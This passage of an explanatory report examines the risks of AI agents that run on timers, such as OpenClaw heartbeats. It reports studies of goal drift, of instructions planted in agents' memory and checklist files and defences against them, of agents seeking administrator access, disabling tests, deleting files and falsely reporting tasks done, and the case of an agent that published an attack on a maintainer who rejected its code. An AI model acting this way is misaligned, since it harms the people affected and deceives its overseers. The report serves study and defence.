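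To find out why the models drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so conversation length was not the main cause. When they emptied the conversation but kept the portfolio, drift no longer rose with the length of the temporary phase. They concluded that models tend to imitate the pattern of their own earlier actions, although they called some of the evidence only suggestive. If they are right, a scheduled job in a fresh session should drift less than a heartbeat in a long-running conversation.

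These four models are from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advised against using the test to compare later models because it was already too easy for the best of the four. Despite this, Menon, Saebo and colleagues ran it on newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure.

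The newer models did worse when they took over from a model that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and then gave its conversation to another model to continue. Qwen3 and the standard Gemini model continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the version of Gemini that reasons at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only the two GPT-5 models recovered consistently. This matters for OpenClaw because its owners can run heartbeats on a cheap model and later continue the same conversation with a stronger one.

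Another of their experiments resembles an owner changing an agent's goal. After the models had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions instead, without mentioning the change in the conversation. Qwen3 and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the Claude version with extended reasoning mostly did too. It is therefore a good idea for an owner who edits a rule to start a new session as well.

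The effect depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, only Qwen3 drifted notably after inheriting a history shaped by pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less confusing than managing a portfolio.

The same six researchers also tested coding agents, in a study closer to how people use written rules. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), they put one rule in an AGENTS.md file and gave the agent twelve programming tasks in a row. In some runs, the code contained comments opposing the rule, ranging from a colleague's casual tip to a notice about a regulator. One rule was to save time by reusing an earlier login check instead of making a new one. With the comments present, GPT-5 mini broke this rule increasingly often, and did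 so in every run by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it.

The models mostly drifted towards security and privacy. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 abandoned rules that required them to expose personal data or write passwords into code, but largely kept rules that forbade this. Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception, and sometimes dropped a privacy rule after reading comments that the full data would be more useful.

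It's debatable whether an agent is at fault for refusing to write passwords into code. A programmer might well stop too if she read that auditors had banned the practice, but she would probably check with whoever wrote the rule. Anyone who can add a comment to the code could make up such a ban. Saebo and colleagues also acknowledge that their programs were small and their rules somewhat contrived.

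These studies show drift within one long conversation. None of them used a timer or let an agent rewrite its own goal between runs. If a drifting agent saved its new interpretation of the goal to USER.md, a fresh session would no longer help, but these studies did not measure how often that happens.

### Why written limits are weak

Most of the limits in these files are sentences that the model interprets. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026), which examined OpenClaw's source code as of 5 March, called the limits in SOUL.md a "soft constraint". The software sends them to the model with every call, but whether they have any effect depends on how the model interprets them that time. A hard constraint would be a check in ordinary code that runs when the agent tries to use a tool.

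Ge rated OpenClaw against four kinds of protection. It could run commands in an isolated environment, but only if the owner switched this on. It kept logs in a folder where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete them. Ge found no hard-coded check that a tool call matched the owner's intent, and no system of narrow, expiring permissions for communication between agents. Ge analyzed the code as of one date, and OpenClaw has changed a good deal since. According to its May documentation, a tool policy operates separately from the text files, and TOOLS.md is guidance that "does not control which tools exist".

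The November template still leaves much to interpretation. It lets the agent freely do "anything the user asked for", including sending emails on her behalf, but requires it to ask before outbound actions she did not request. A model could reasonably decide either way on whether the owner requested the second email to Harris's accountant. She asked for a similar one two months earlier, and the rule in USER.md makes the second look requested.

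A written limit can also fail to reach the model. If MEMORY.md grows too long, OpenClaw leaves the file intact on disk but truncates the copy that goes into the prompt. An owner who checks the file will see her rule there, even though it may be missing from the prompt. OpenClaw also keeps MEMORY.md out of group chats to protect privacy, so if the agent has saved a rule like "never mention Harris's debts" there, the rule will be missing in the group chats where it matters most.

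Sometimes an agent goes beyond what its owner wanted even when the limit reaches the model. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a basic security check that ended with the agent changing the firewall and stopping services until nobody could reach the system. No attacker was involved, and each step seemed justified when the agent took it. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

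Anyone can read and correct text without special tools, and it is good for expressing preferences that no permission setting covers, such as being gentle with Harris because he is an old customer. But it is a poor way to prevent anything that must never happen, and OpenClaw's personality guide warns against turning SOUL.md into a security policy.

Ge's alternative is to have a second model compare each risky tool call with the original task before the software runs it. In tests, five such judges caught between 93.0% and 98.5% of malicious calls in two of the three categories of attack. But if only 1% of calls were malicious, more than three quarters of the calls blocked by the best locally run judge would be false alarms. The check also fails when a heartbeat agent takes its task from a saved file that contains a bad instruction, because the judge will approve any action that matches the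 task.

### Planted instructions

An outsider can also use these files to influence the agent. If a stranger's email gets the agent to save a line in its checklist, that line will look just like the owner's instructions in later runs. Deng and colleagues showed this with OpenClaw's memory, where an attacker's false rule made the agent refuse harmless requests in later sessions.

CarryoverBench (Xu et al., October 2026) measures how often such planted instructions get in and how long they last. It has 12 everyday scenarios, including banking, shopping, email and travel booking. The attacker can put text in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, but can't access the agent's files directly and takes no further part. In 35 of the 101 attack tasks, the attacker tries to cause harm in the same session. In another 30, the attacker tries to get an instruction into the heartbeat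 checklist, and in the remaining 36, into long-term memory.

The researchers ran five models in Nanobot, with imitation tools so that no real money or data moved. They scored two events separately. Planting means that the agent saved the instruction, and firing means that it carried the instruction out in a later session. The overall chance of success is

P(success) = P(planted) × P(fired | planted)

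Five rounds followed each planting attempt. Each round used a fresh agent that had the same files but no memory of the conversation. In the heartbeat rounds, the agent received only the standard heartbeat prompt, with no user present. The table converts the published percentages for the heartbeat tasks into counts out of 30.

| Model | Planted | Fired in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
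|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 (3.3%) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 (10%) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GLM-5 | 12 (40%) | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (60%) | 17 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 (93.3%) | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 21 |
| All five | 62 | 55 | 54 | 53 | 52 | 50 |

The choice of model affected how easily an outsider could plant an instruction far more than the attacker's phrasing did. In a side experiment with eight styles of wording, planting rates ranged from about 13% to 94% between models, but only from 55% to 70% between styles. The models behaved more alike once an instruction was in the file, and between 81% and 89% of all planted instructions took effect in any given round.

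Xu and colleagues conclude that planted instructions fire again "without measurable decay". Their table supports a slightly weaker claim. The results for Gemini, GLM-5 and Qwen3 all decline a little between the first round and the fifth, and the total falls in every round, from 55 to 50. Each model's decline is only one or two tasks, at 3.3 percentage points per task, so it could easily be chance, though it might also be real but slow. In related tests on the Hermes agent, some models found the results of earlier rounds in their folders and treated the job as already done. Five rounds on a half-hourly timer cover only two and a half hours, so they provide little evidence about what happens after a month.

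The researchers explain the persistence convincingly, though, by pointing out that the file doesn't change between rounds and a fresh agent has no reason to suspect it. In one recorded case, GLM-5 read a planted entry in its checklist, sent the message the entry called for, and then replied HEARTBEAT_OK. Under OpenClaw's old default rules, the owner would not have been notified.

Instructions planted in long-term memory were less dependable. They took effect when the user later repeated or rephrased her original request, but never when she asked for something different, even on the same subject. That follow-up test covered only GLM-5 and Qwen3, with a total of 34 planted instructions. With a heartbeat, the attacker doesn't need the user to make a matching request, because the timer triggers the instructions. GLM-5 was also less cautious without a user present. It carried out nearly all of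 the instructions planted in its memory when it ran on the heartbeat and had nobody to ask, but fewer than half when a user was in the conversation, where it often hesitated over an unfamiliar address.

Newer models have replaced the ones in this test, so its planting rates are a poor guide to what a deployer would see today. The software around the model determines how a saved line comes back in later runs, and a better model helps only if it refuses to save the line or questions it later.

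### Attempts to defend the files

Xu and colleagues tried three text-based defences on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3. The first added general safety principles to the prompt, such as changing stored preferences only at the user's explicit request. It cut heartbeat plantings from 12 to 1 for GLM-5 and from 3 to none for Claude, but they rose from 28 to 29 for Qwen3. With this defence, Claude's score on the legitimate tasks fell from 87.9% to 78.6%.

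The second defence was to tell the agents that they could review their memory and checklist files and edit or remove entries. The agents made no edits or deletions in any of the later rounds. But the invitation was weak, because the same text instructed them to follow the files' contents and allowed changes only "when necessary". A direct order to check each entry against the owner's known wishes might have worked better. Some models did save fewer planted instructions under this defence, apparently because they declined to go along with the original email. Qwen3, for example, went from 28 to 21 on the heartbeat tasks.

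The third defence wrapped the saved files in a label marking them as untrusted data. It lowered the success rate of attacks through both kinds of file, from 66.7% to 48.5% for Qwen3, from 24.2% to 12.1% for GLM-5 and from 16.7% to 3.0% for Claude, without hurting performance on legitimate tasks. Nearly all of the improvement again came because fewer instructions were planted. Qwen3 still carried out about 90% of the instructions planted in its heartbeat checklist. GLM-5 carried out a smaller share than before, but the researchers saw a similar difference when they reran the test without the label.

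In principle, a label like this could lead an agent to ignore its owner's genuine instructions, because they are in the same files. An agent that took the warning literally would also stop chasing late invoices.

When Xu and colleagues repeated the memory attacks with Hermes as the software around the model, success rates fell from 52.8% to 27.8% for Qwen3 and from 22.2% to 5.6% for Claude. Hermes has a scanner for suspicious memory entries, but it flagged none of the 89 files containing attacks. The researchers attribute the drop to the models' own caution, which Hermes's wider set of tools seemed to bring out. They did not test Hermes's scheduled jobs, so the results don't cover planted instructions that a timer sets off. They recommend controls that don't depend on the model detecting an attack, such as quarantining new memory entries before they take effect and restricting where the agent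 can send data.

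## Why risk changes when work continues after a task is closed

An owner's genuine instructions stay in the agent's files just as planted ones do, and they can remain there after the task is over. A task closes when the work is done, the owner cancels it, a third party refuses it, or circumstances make it pointless. An assistant stops in each case, but a heartbeat agent has to recognise that the task is over and save that conclusion where its next run will find it.

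### Four ways a task can close

Suppose the owner of the small firm asks an assistant to send Harris a payment reminder, or instead tells a heartbeat agent to keep customers paying on time.

| How the task closes | What the assistant does | What the heartbeat agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Harris pays, so the work is done | Nothing more | Start reminding him about his next invoice before it is due |
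| The owner decides to write off the debt | Nothing more, unless she asks | Continue, if she told a colleague but not the agent |
| Harris's accountant asks the firm to stop writing | Nothing, until she asks what he replied | Try Harris's other address, or his business partner |
| Harris's firm goes bankrupt, so reminders are pointless | At worst, send one wasted email | Send reminders every few days to a firm that can't pay |

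A good agent might act sensibly in every row, but the owner's instruction doesn't define when the work ends, so the agent has to work that out each time.

Even within a single run, agents sometimes fail to detect that they have finished. *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025) describes a phone agent that, when asked to turn on Bluetooth, could keep tapping the switch, turning it on and off. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) calls this kind of fault a "termination miss", in which an agent continues to act after giving its final answer.

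An agent can also declare a job finished while part of it is still running. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent to write the time of its last check to a file and watch for that time going out of date. The agent started two background programs with no end condition, announced "Setup Complete!" and left them running.

Cancelling a task can fail in a similar way. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested how three coding agents stop background tasks. Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running in all five trials. Codex CLI stopped its task properly, and Gemini CLI had no stop tool.

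There is less evidence about how agents respond when a user changes her mind. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 165 web tasks and interrupted them about 60% of the way through. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral Large 3 about 23%. The models would have failed some of those tasks even without the interruption. The messages added, corrected or removed details, but none told the agent to drop the task, so the study doesn't show how well agents obey a full cancellation.

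### Goals that never end

Suppose someone tells an agent to submit one patch to a software project's maintainers and report whether they accept it. If they refuse, the agent reports that and the job is over. If the goal is instead to "fix bugs in science software", a refusal leaves the goal unmet. At its next run, the agent reads the same goal and can find the same bug.

An agent whose patch is rejected may move on to another project. But it could also treat the refusal as an obstacle and resubmit the patch, look for a more sympathetic maintainer or argue with the first one. The goal's wording doesn't rule out any of these. The agent MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer at matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, after he rejected its code.

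*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five conditions that should end an agent's loop: it has achieved the goal, taken a maximum number of steps, used up its budget, stopped making progress, or hit an error it can't recover from. Only the first counts as success. An agent that fixes bugs in scientific software can never achieve its goal, because there will always be another bug, so it relies on the other four conditions to stop.

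Those limits are also usually set for one run. A heartbeat agent can correctly stop at 2:00 because it has used up its budget, then start again at 2:30 with a new one. To end the work permanently, the deployer needs a condition that applies across all runs, such as an end date or a rule that removes an item from the list after a refusal.

An agent can also treat a broad goal as permission to expand its scope, for example by changing another worker's code or touching a live system. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which lists failures that recurred in long-running software work, calls this "authority drift".

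### Experiments on agents that don't stop

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct test so far, ImpasseBench, which is built from 102 software repair tasks. The researchers made solvable tasks impossible or misleading by adding one of twelve faults, such as a locked folder or a missing component. They then tested eight model setups in a total of 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

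For each fault, the researchers defined what an agent would need to see to know that it was stuck. In one task, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder that it could read but not change. By step 5, it had failed to make an edit, seen that the administrator account owned the folder, and failed to change the permissions. That was enough evidence to stop and ask for help, but it kept retrying, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

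The table covers faults that only outside help could fix. In half the runs, the agent had an extra tool for handing the problem to a person and instructions to use it for such faults.

| Behaviour | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average tool calls after the agent had enough evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of that point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that used up all 80 steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
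| Runs with an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Agents without the tool had enough evidence by step 7.5 on average. They could have stopped honestly by submitting their work marked as unverified, so the overrun isn't explained by the lack of an honest way to stop. Chen and colleagues attribute the overrun to training that rewards models for completing tasks. The tool and its instructions made it acceptable to leave a task unfinished, which may be why they helped so much.

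The unsafe requests included guessing passwords and disabling tests. Every one the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. This is the best experimental support for the worry about refusals, although a locked folder is a much simpler refusal than a person saying no.

The models differed widely in how long they kept working. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra never reached the step limit, even without the tool, and made only about ten or eleven more calls after they had enough evidence. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 often reached it. Stopping within the limit didn't rule out unsafe requests, since Sol still made one in 4.1% of runs without the tool. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 18.0%.

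Making it easier to stop also led the agent to give up too early in some runs. Some faults cleared after two failed attempts, so the agent only needed to try again, but in ten runs with the tool, nine of them Terra's, it handed over the problem without fixing anything. In another condition, the reported bug was already absent, so there was nothing to fix, and the tool made no significant difference.

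ImpasseBench had no timer to start new runs, and the 80-step limit ended any run that hadn't already stopped. A heartbeat agent would get a new step allowance at its next run. If it had saved a note that only an administrator could unlock the folder, it might leave the problem alone. Without that note, it could make the same attempts again, though the study didn't test this.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) found the opposite problem. It tested coding agents that had to keep building on their own earlier work, and failing agents usually stopped with time to spare. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no problem. The two studies are compatible, and the same agent may show both faults. An agent that sees some tests pass has a reason to stop, while one facing a locked folder keeps getting errors.

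### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Running an agent more often gives it more chances to do harm. Suppose every run has the same probability p of including a harmful act, and that one run has no effect on the next. The chance that a single run is harmless is 1 − p, so the chance of at least one harmful act in n runs is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the chance of a harmful act, p, is 0.001 for each run or turn. An agent that runs every half hour runs 1,440 times in 30 days, so its chance of at least one harmful act is about 76%. An assistant that answers five messages a day has 150 turns in the same period, and its chance is about 14%.

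The value of p here is invented, so 76% is not a forecast. With p at one in 100,000, the figures fall to about 1.4% and 0.15%. The heartbeat agent still has nearly ten times the risk because it runs nearly ten times as often.

Even that ratio is probably too high, because most runs take no action. In the example day, only six runs filed something or wrote a message. If only those six carry any risk, there are 180 risky runs in a month and the chance is about 16%, close to the assistant's. The true figure is likely somewhat higher, since an agent that finds nothing to do may still have read a stranger's email.

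The assumption of independent runs is harder to fix, because a heartbeat agent's runs share the same files. Suppose the only danger is a one in a thousand chance that the checklist contains a bad line, which would cause harm in every run. The chance of any harm during the month is then only 0.1%, but if harm occurs, it occurs in all 1,440 runs. Independent runs would have the same average of 1.44 harmful runs a month, but some harm would be likely, and it would usually be limited to a few runs.

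Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, and p can change over time. A mistake in the agent's notes makes later mistakes more likely, while a correction makes them less likely. Ding and colleagues point out that if an agent forgets everything between tasks, its designer can largely judge safety one task at a time. For an agent with persistent state, checking that the prompt is clean and the tool call is authorised is not enough to judge safety, because the agent's files may already contain a mistake or something harmful.

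### Time until someone notices

The amount of harm also depends on how long a fault continues. For faults that repeat, a rough estimate is

harm = r × t × c

where r is the number of harmful actions per hour, t is the number of hours before somebody notices and stops them, and c is the average harm from each.

Suppose the agent runs every 30 minutes and fails to record that it has reminded Harris, so it sends him another reminder on each run. If this starts at 23:00 and the owner looks at her sent mail at 7:00, Harris will have 16 emails. In the middle of the working day she might notice within an hour, after two emails, so the same fault does more harm overnight. From 17:00 on a Friday to 9:00 on Monday, the agent would send 128 emails.

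If the same fault affected five customers, the overnight total would be 80. Running the agent every four hours at night would cut Harris's share to two, even if the owner didn't fix the fault.

The estimate doesn't work for harm that happens all at once. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file at 23:00 has done all the damage by 23:01, although the owner may be more likely to recover the file if she finds out quickly. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an older OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices only when it is too late for a refund.

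An assistant could make the same purchase, but its user is more likely to be there when it does. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, cite an international assessment which found that agent failures pose distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene.

### What goes out of date

#### Permission

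An agent may still be technically able to act on an approval that no longer reflects what the owner wants. If the owner approves a discount for Harris on Monday and changes her mind on Tuesday, an agent that saved Monday's approval may still offer the discount on Wednesday.

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) measured how often agents act on such stale permission. In 18 tasks, an agent read an approval, prepared a change and then made it. Its instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the researcher withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. Depending on the experimental condition, the agent received either no signal, a notice of the change, or a tool for checking the current status. Each model had 36 runs per condition, but Claude Fable 5's provider refused some of them.

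| Model | Unauthorised changes with no signal | With a notice | With a status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The figures for no signal overstate how careless the agents were. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent had no way to discover the change, so finishing the task counted as unauthorised however careful it was. In the other 14, it could have found out by rereading the records, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorised change in 8 of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9.

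The status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12. These tasks were short, but a heartbeat agent may act on an approval that is weeks old. An owner who cancels something should therefore tell the agent directly rather than rely on it to check.

Software can make this mistake too. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in which an agent product did something its user's approval didn't cover. In five, something had changed after the approval, and four of those concerned OpenClaw. In one of the four, OpenClaw would run a script the owner had approved even if someone had since rewritten it.

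#### Information

An agent's notes can be out of date by the time it uses them. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Experience Rot*, using six models and small calendar, task and mail services. After an agent completed a task successfully, the researchers changed one detail of the service without announcing it and gave the agent a similar task.

In one case, the calendar's participant field was renamed from "attendees" to "guests". The agent could see the new name but used the old one. The calendar accepted the request and saved a meeting with nobody invited, and the agent told the user it had scheduled the event.

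When the documentation was incomplete, agents with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 63% for agents with no experience and 100% for those whose experience was still correct. With complete documentation, agents with no experience nearly always succeeded, but those with outdated experience succeeded only 26% to 49% of the time. In that condition, 347 of the 348 failed runs ended with a report that the task was done.

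The problem got worse when the agent had more past tasks to draw on. This is another reason to doubt that runs are independent, since a long record of success can raise the chance of failure after a change. The researchers designed the services to accept outdated requests without returning an error, which made the mistakes hard to notice. Some real services do this, but a service that returned an error would give the agent a chance to correct itself. Checking the saved result also worked, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

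#### Access

If the owner connected her bank account in March so the agent could look for Harris's payment, the connection may still be there in October. *Lingering Authority* (2026) uses the phrase in its title to mean access that remains after the task that justified it has closed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists a task's completion and cancellation among the events that should end such access.

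Unused access does no harm by itself, but it increases what a later mistake or a planted instruction can do.

#### Running costs

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work, includes a category for agents that keep running or checking without making progress. In one example from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. The agents were still going at least nine days later, and one had set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

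The looping exchange was a good demonstration of work without an end, but it used only about 60,000 tokens, less than OpenClaw's estimate for a single heartbeat in a long conversation. An ordinary half-hourly timer that nobody reviews could use far more while looking completely normal.

### The case for regular checks

A timer can arguably make an agent safer. When an assistant wrongly reports success, the error remains until someone finds it. A heartbeat agent can check again half an hour later, discover that a meeting it scheduled has no guests, and fix it. *Multi-step SWE* found that failing agents often stop early and report success, so a second check could catch some of these failures. It would also help with temporary faults like those in ImpasseBench, where agents sometimes gave up just before the problem cleared. But the agent has to check the actual result, because if it reads only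 its own note saying "done", it will repeat the mistake.

Many scheduled jobs only read data. An agent that lists unpaid invoices can get the list wrong or send it to the wrong person, but without permission to change invoices it can't delete one, even if it runs 1,440 times a month. Agents can also recognise when to stop. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher told an agent to keep checking for recently changed files until nothing had changed, and it stopped after about three minutes.

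A single broad request can also be dangerous. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes about 7,500 one-off tasks in 500 scenarios, with no timer and no attacker. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and the only copy of some important passwords. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords.

Across all the scenarios, three products that didn't ask before continuing went beyond the request in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. A fourth, which did ask, did so in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. At a rate of 5.4%, 26 requests would give the same 76% chance of at least one overstep as 1,440 runs at a rate of one in a thousand. This comparison is biased against one-off requests, because the researchers chose scenarios in which a careless agent would do something wrong. But it shows how easily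 a higher chance of overstepping per run (p) can outweigh a smaller number of runs (n).

Claude Code's rate in matched scenarios rose from 0% to 17.1% when Qu and colleagues removed an explicit statement of what it was allowed to do. A scheduled job that names one folder and one kind of file may therefore be safer than a request to clean up a computer.

### Which features carry the risk

The risk comes mainly from a goal with no end, the ability to make changes that are hard to undo, saved permissions and facts that nobody rechecks, and long periods when nobody monitors the agent. A timer carries little risk by itself, but it makes each of these worse because the agent keeps acting.

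A job that runs every half hour and only lists unpaid invoices has almost none of these features. A one-off request to clean up a computer is vague and lets the agent delete files, but the user will probably see the result that day. An agent that fixes bugs in science software, with its own accounts and permission to publish, can have all of them. The owner of the small firm could remove the open-ended goal but keep the timer by telling her agent to remind Harris twice about the March invoice and then ask her what to do.

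## What agents left running have done

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, after he rejected its code. It is the best-known case of an agent that kept acting after someone rejected its work. Shambaugh described it on his blog, The Shamblog, in four posts that share the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, has reprinted some of them. Shambaugh is both the target of the attack and the main source on it, but he published the agent's activity data and quoted its operator at length, so others can check part of his account.

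### The closed request

Matplotlib, a charting library, has about 130 million downloads a month. Anyone can propose a change to its code by opening a pull request, which a maintainer then accepts or closes. The maintainers were already struggling with poor proposals from coding agents, so they had made a rule that each proposal must involve a person who can show that they understand the change.

Shambaugh had found a small way to speed up the library. He could have made the change himself in less time than he spent writing it up and measuring the gain, but he explained in his second post that he wanted to leave it for a new programmer to learn from.

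According to DeepakNess, in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, an agent called MJ Rathbun took on a matplotlib task and claimed a 36% improvement. Shambaugh, the maintainer, closed the request with a brief comment saying that the contributor was an OpenClaw agent, based on its own website, and that the issue was for humans.

An assistant would have stopped once the request was closed, but about half an hour later, by DeepakNess's account, the agent commented on it with a link to an article about Shambaugh on the agent's own blog. "Judge the code, not the coder," the agent wrote in the comment. The programmer Simon Willison quoted it the next day in a blog entry that borrows Shambaugh's title (2026). The agent's article has the date 11 February 2026 in its web address.

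The article was about 1,100 words long. The agent went through Shambaugh's past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, searched the web for personal information about him, and got some of its facts wrong. It attributed the refusal to insecurity and accused him of protecting "his little fiefdom". In a second post, "Two Hours of War", it listed what it had learned, including the advice to fight back.

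The agent then apologised in a post preserved by Longterm Wiki, whose web address is also dated 11 February. It began, "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer," and acknowledged that the maintainers had reserved the issue for new human contributors. But it left the attack online and continued to send code to other projects.

The maintainers later decided that the speed-up depended too much on the machine and wasn't worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw about the attack took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. Ars Technica then ran an article about the case that attributed made-up quotations to him. Its reporter had used AI, and the site withdrew the article. MJ Rathbun had no part in the article, but it added to the false record about Shambaugh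 and made that record harder to correct.

### What the operator had set up

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not the people the agent might write about. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. As a result, nobody outside the project knows which model wrote the attack on the developer.

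MJ Rathbun had broad standing instructions to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests. The operator told it to create and manage its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions on GitHub and responding to issues. The operator also told it to blog often about its work and its interactions on GitHub, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

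These instructions could have produced the attack without anyone ordering it. A scheduled check would find Shambaugh's comment, and the agent had separate instructions to respond and to write about the exchange in public. The published instructions don't cover what to do after a refusal.

The operator said their messages to the agent were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment or a mention, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent had therefore been consulting its operator, at least some of the time, until the operator discouraged it. After it passed on the angry reaction to its article, the operator said they replied only, "you should act more professional".

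In the statement, the operator denies ordering the attack or reviewing it, but between those two denials writes that they "did tell it what to say or how to respond". In context this looks like a missing "not", and Shambaugh reads the whole passage as a denial.

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file that sets its personality. It begins with the statement that the agent is important and "a scientific programming God!" It also includes instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and not stand down when right. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contains no jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) and no instruction to be malicious.

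Under the file's heading "The Only Real Rule", the agent must not be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else is "fair game". Most people would say that the article broke the first part, but a model that has just read that it must push back against bullies can also treat a public attack as standing up for itself. The software did not check posts against the rule before the agent published them.

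The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator didn't explain why. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account then became inactive.

### How far the agent acted alone

In his fourth post, which the AI Incident Database carries, Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations.

| Explanation | His odds | Evidence he gives for it |
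|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction, review or approval | 75% | Activity day and night; long posts written too fast for a person; a quick apology and no further attacks; the operator's denial |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | An anonymous operator who apologised half-heartedly and waited six days; no logs beyond GitHub; the chance to message the agent at any time |
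| There was no agent, and a person wrote the article or prompted it in a chat | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind; many people pose as bots on Moltbook |

The activity record is the strongest evidence because it doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. Robert Lehmann, a reader, showed Shambaugh how to extract the agent's actions from GitHub. Shambaugh reported in his third post on The Shamblog that the agent had worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack 8 hours in. That puts publication early on Wednesday 11 February, which matches the date in the article's URL.

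The activity came at regular intervals for 59 hours, too long and too steadily for a person typing, so software clearly produced most of it. But the record would look the same if the operator had sent the agent one angry message in the seventh hour. Shambaugh also sorted the activity by time of day, but the pattern mostly reflected when American users were writing to the agent, so it doesn't show when the operator was awake.

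The writing style is also good evidence that a model wrote the attack. The agent's posts have the habits of AI prose and use straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes, a wandering argument and the curly apostrophes of a word processor. Like the earlier evidence, though, the style doesn't show whether the operator asked for the attack.

The case for 75% over 20% therefore depends on what people and agents would probably do. Shambaugh argues that a troll would have attacked more maintainers, and that an attentive operator would have taken the article down after the apology. But there was a lot of hype about OpenClaw, and somebody might have wanted a dramatic story. A cryptocurrency named after the agent appeared an hour or two after the story spread on the forum Hacker News, though Shambaugh thinks strangers made it to profit from the attention. His odds are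 a well-informed judgement rather than a calculation, and a reader who trusts the anonymous operator less could reasonably put the second explanation well above 20%.

The activity record makes the third explanation hard to believe. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study that estimated 54% of activity on Moltbook came from people posing as bots. But Moltbook is a different site, and he notes that the figure may include people who merely prompted their agents.

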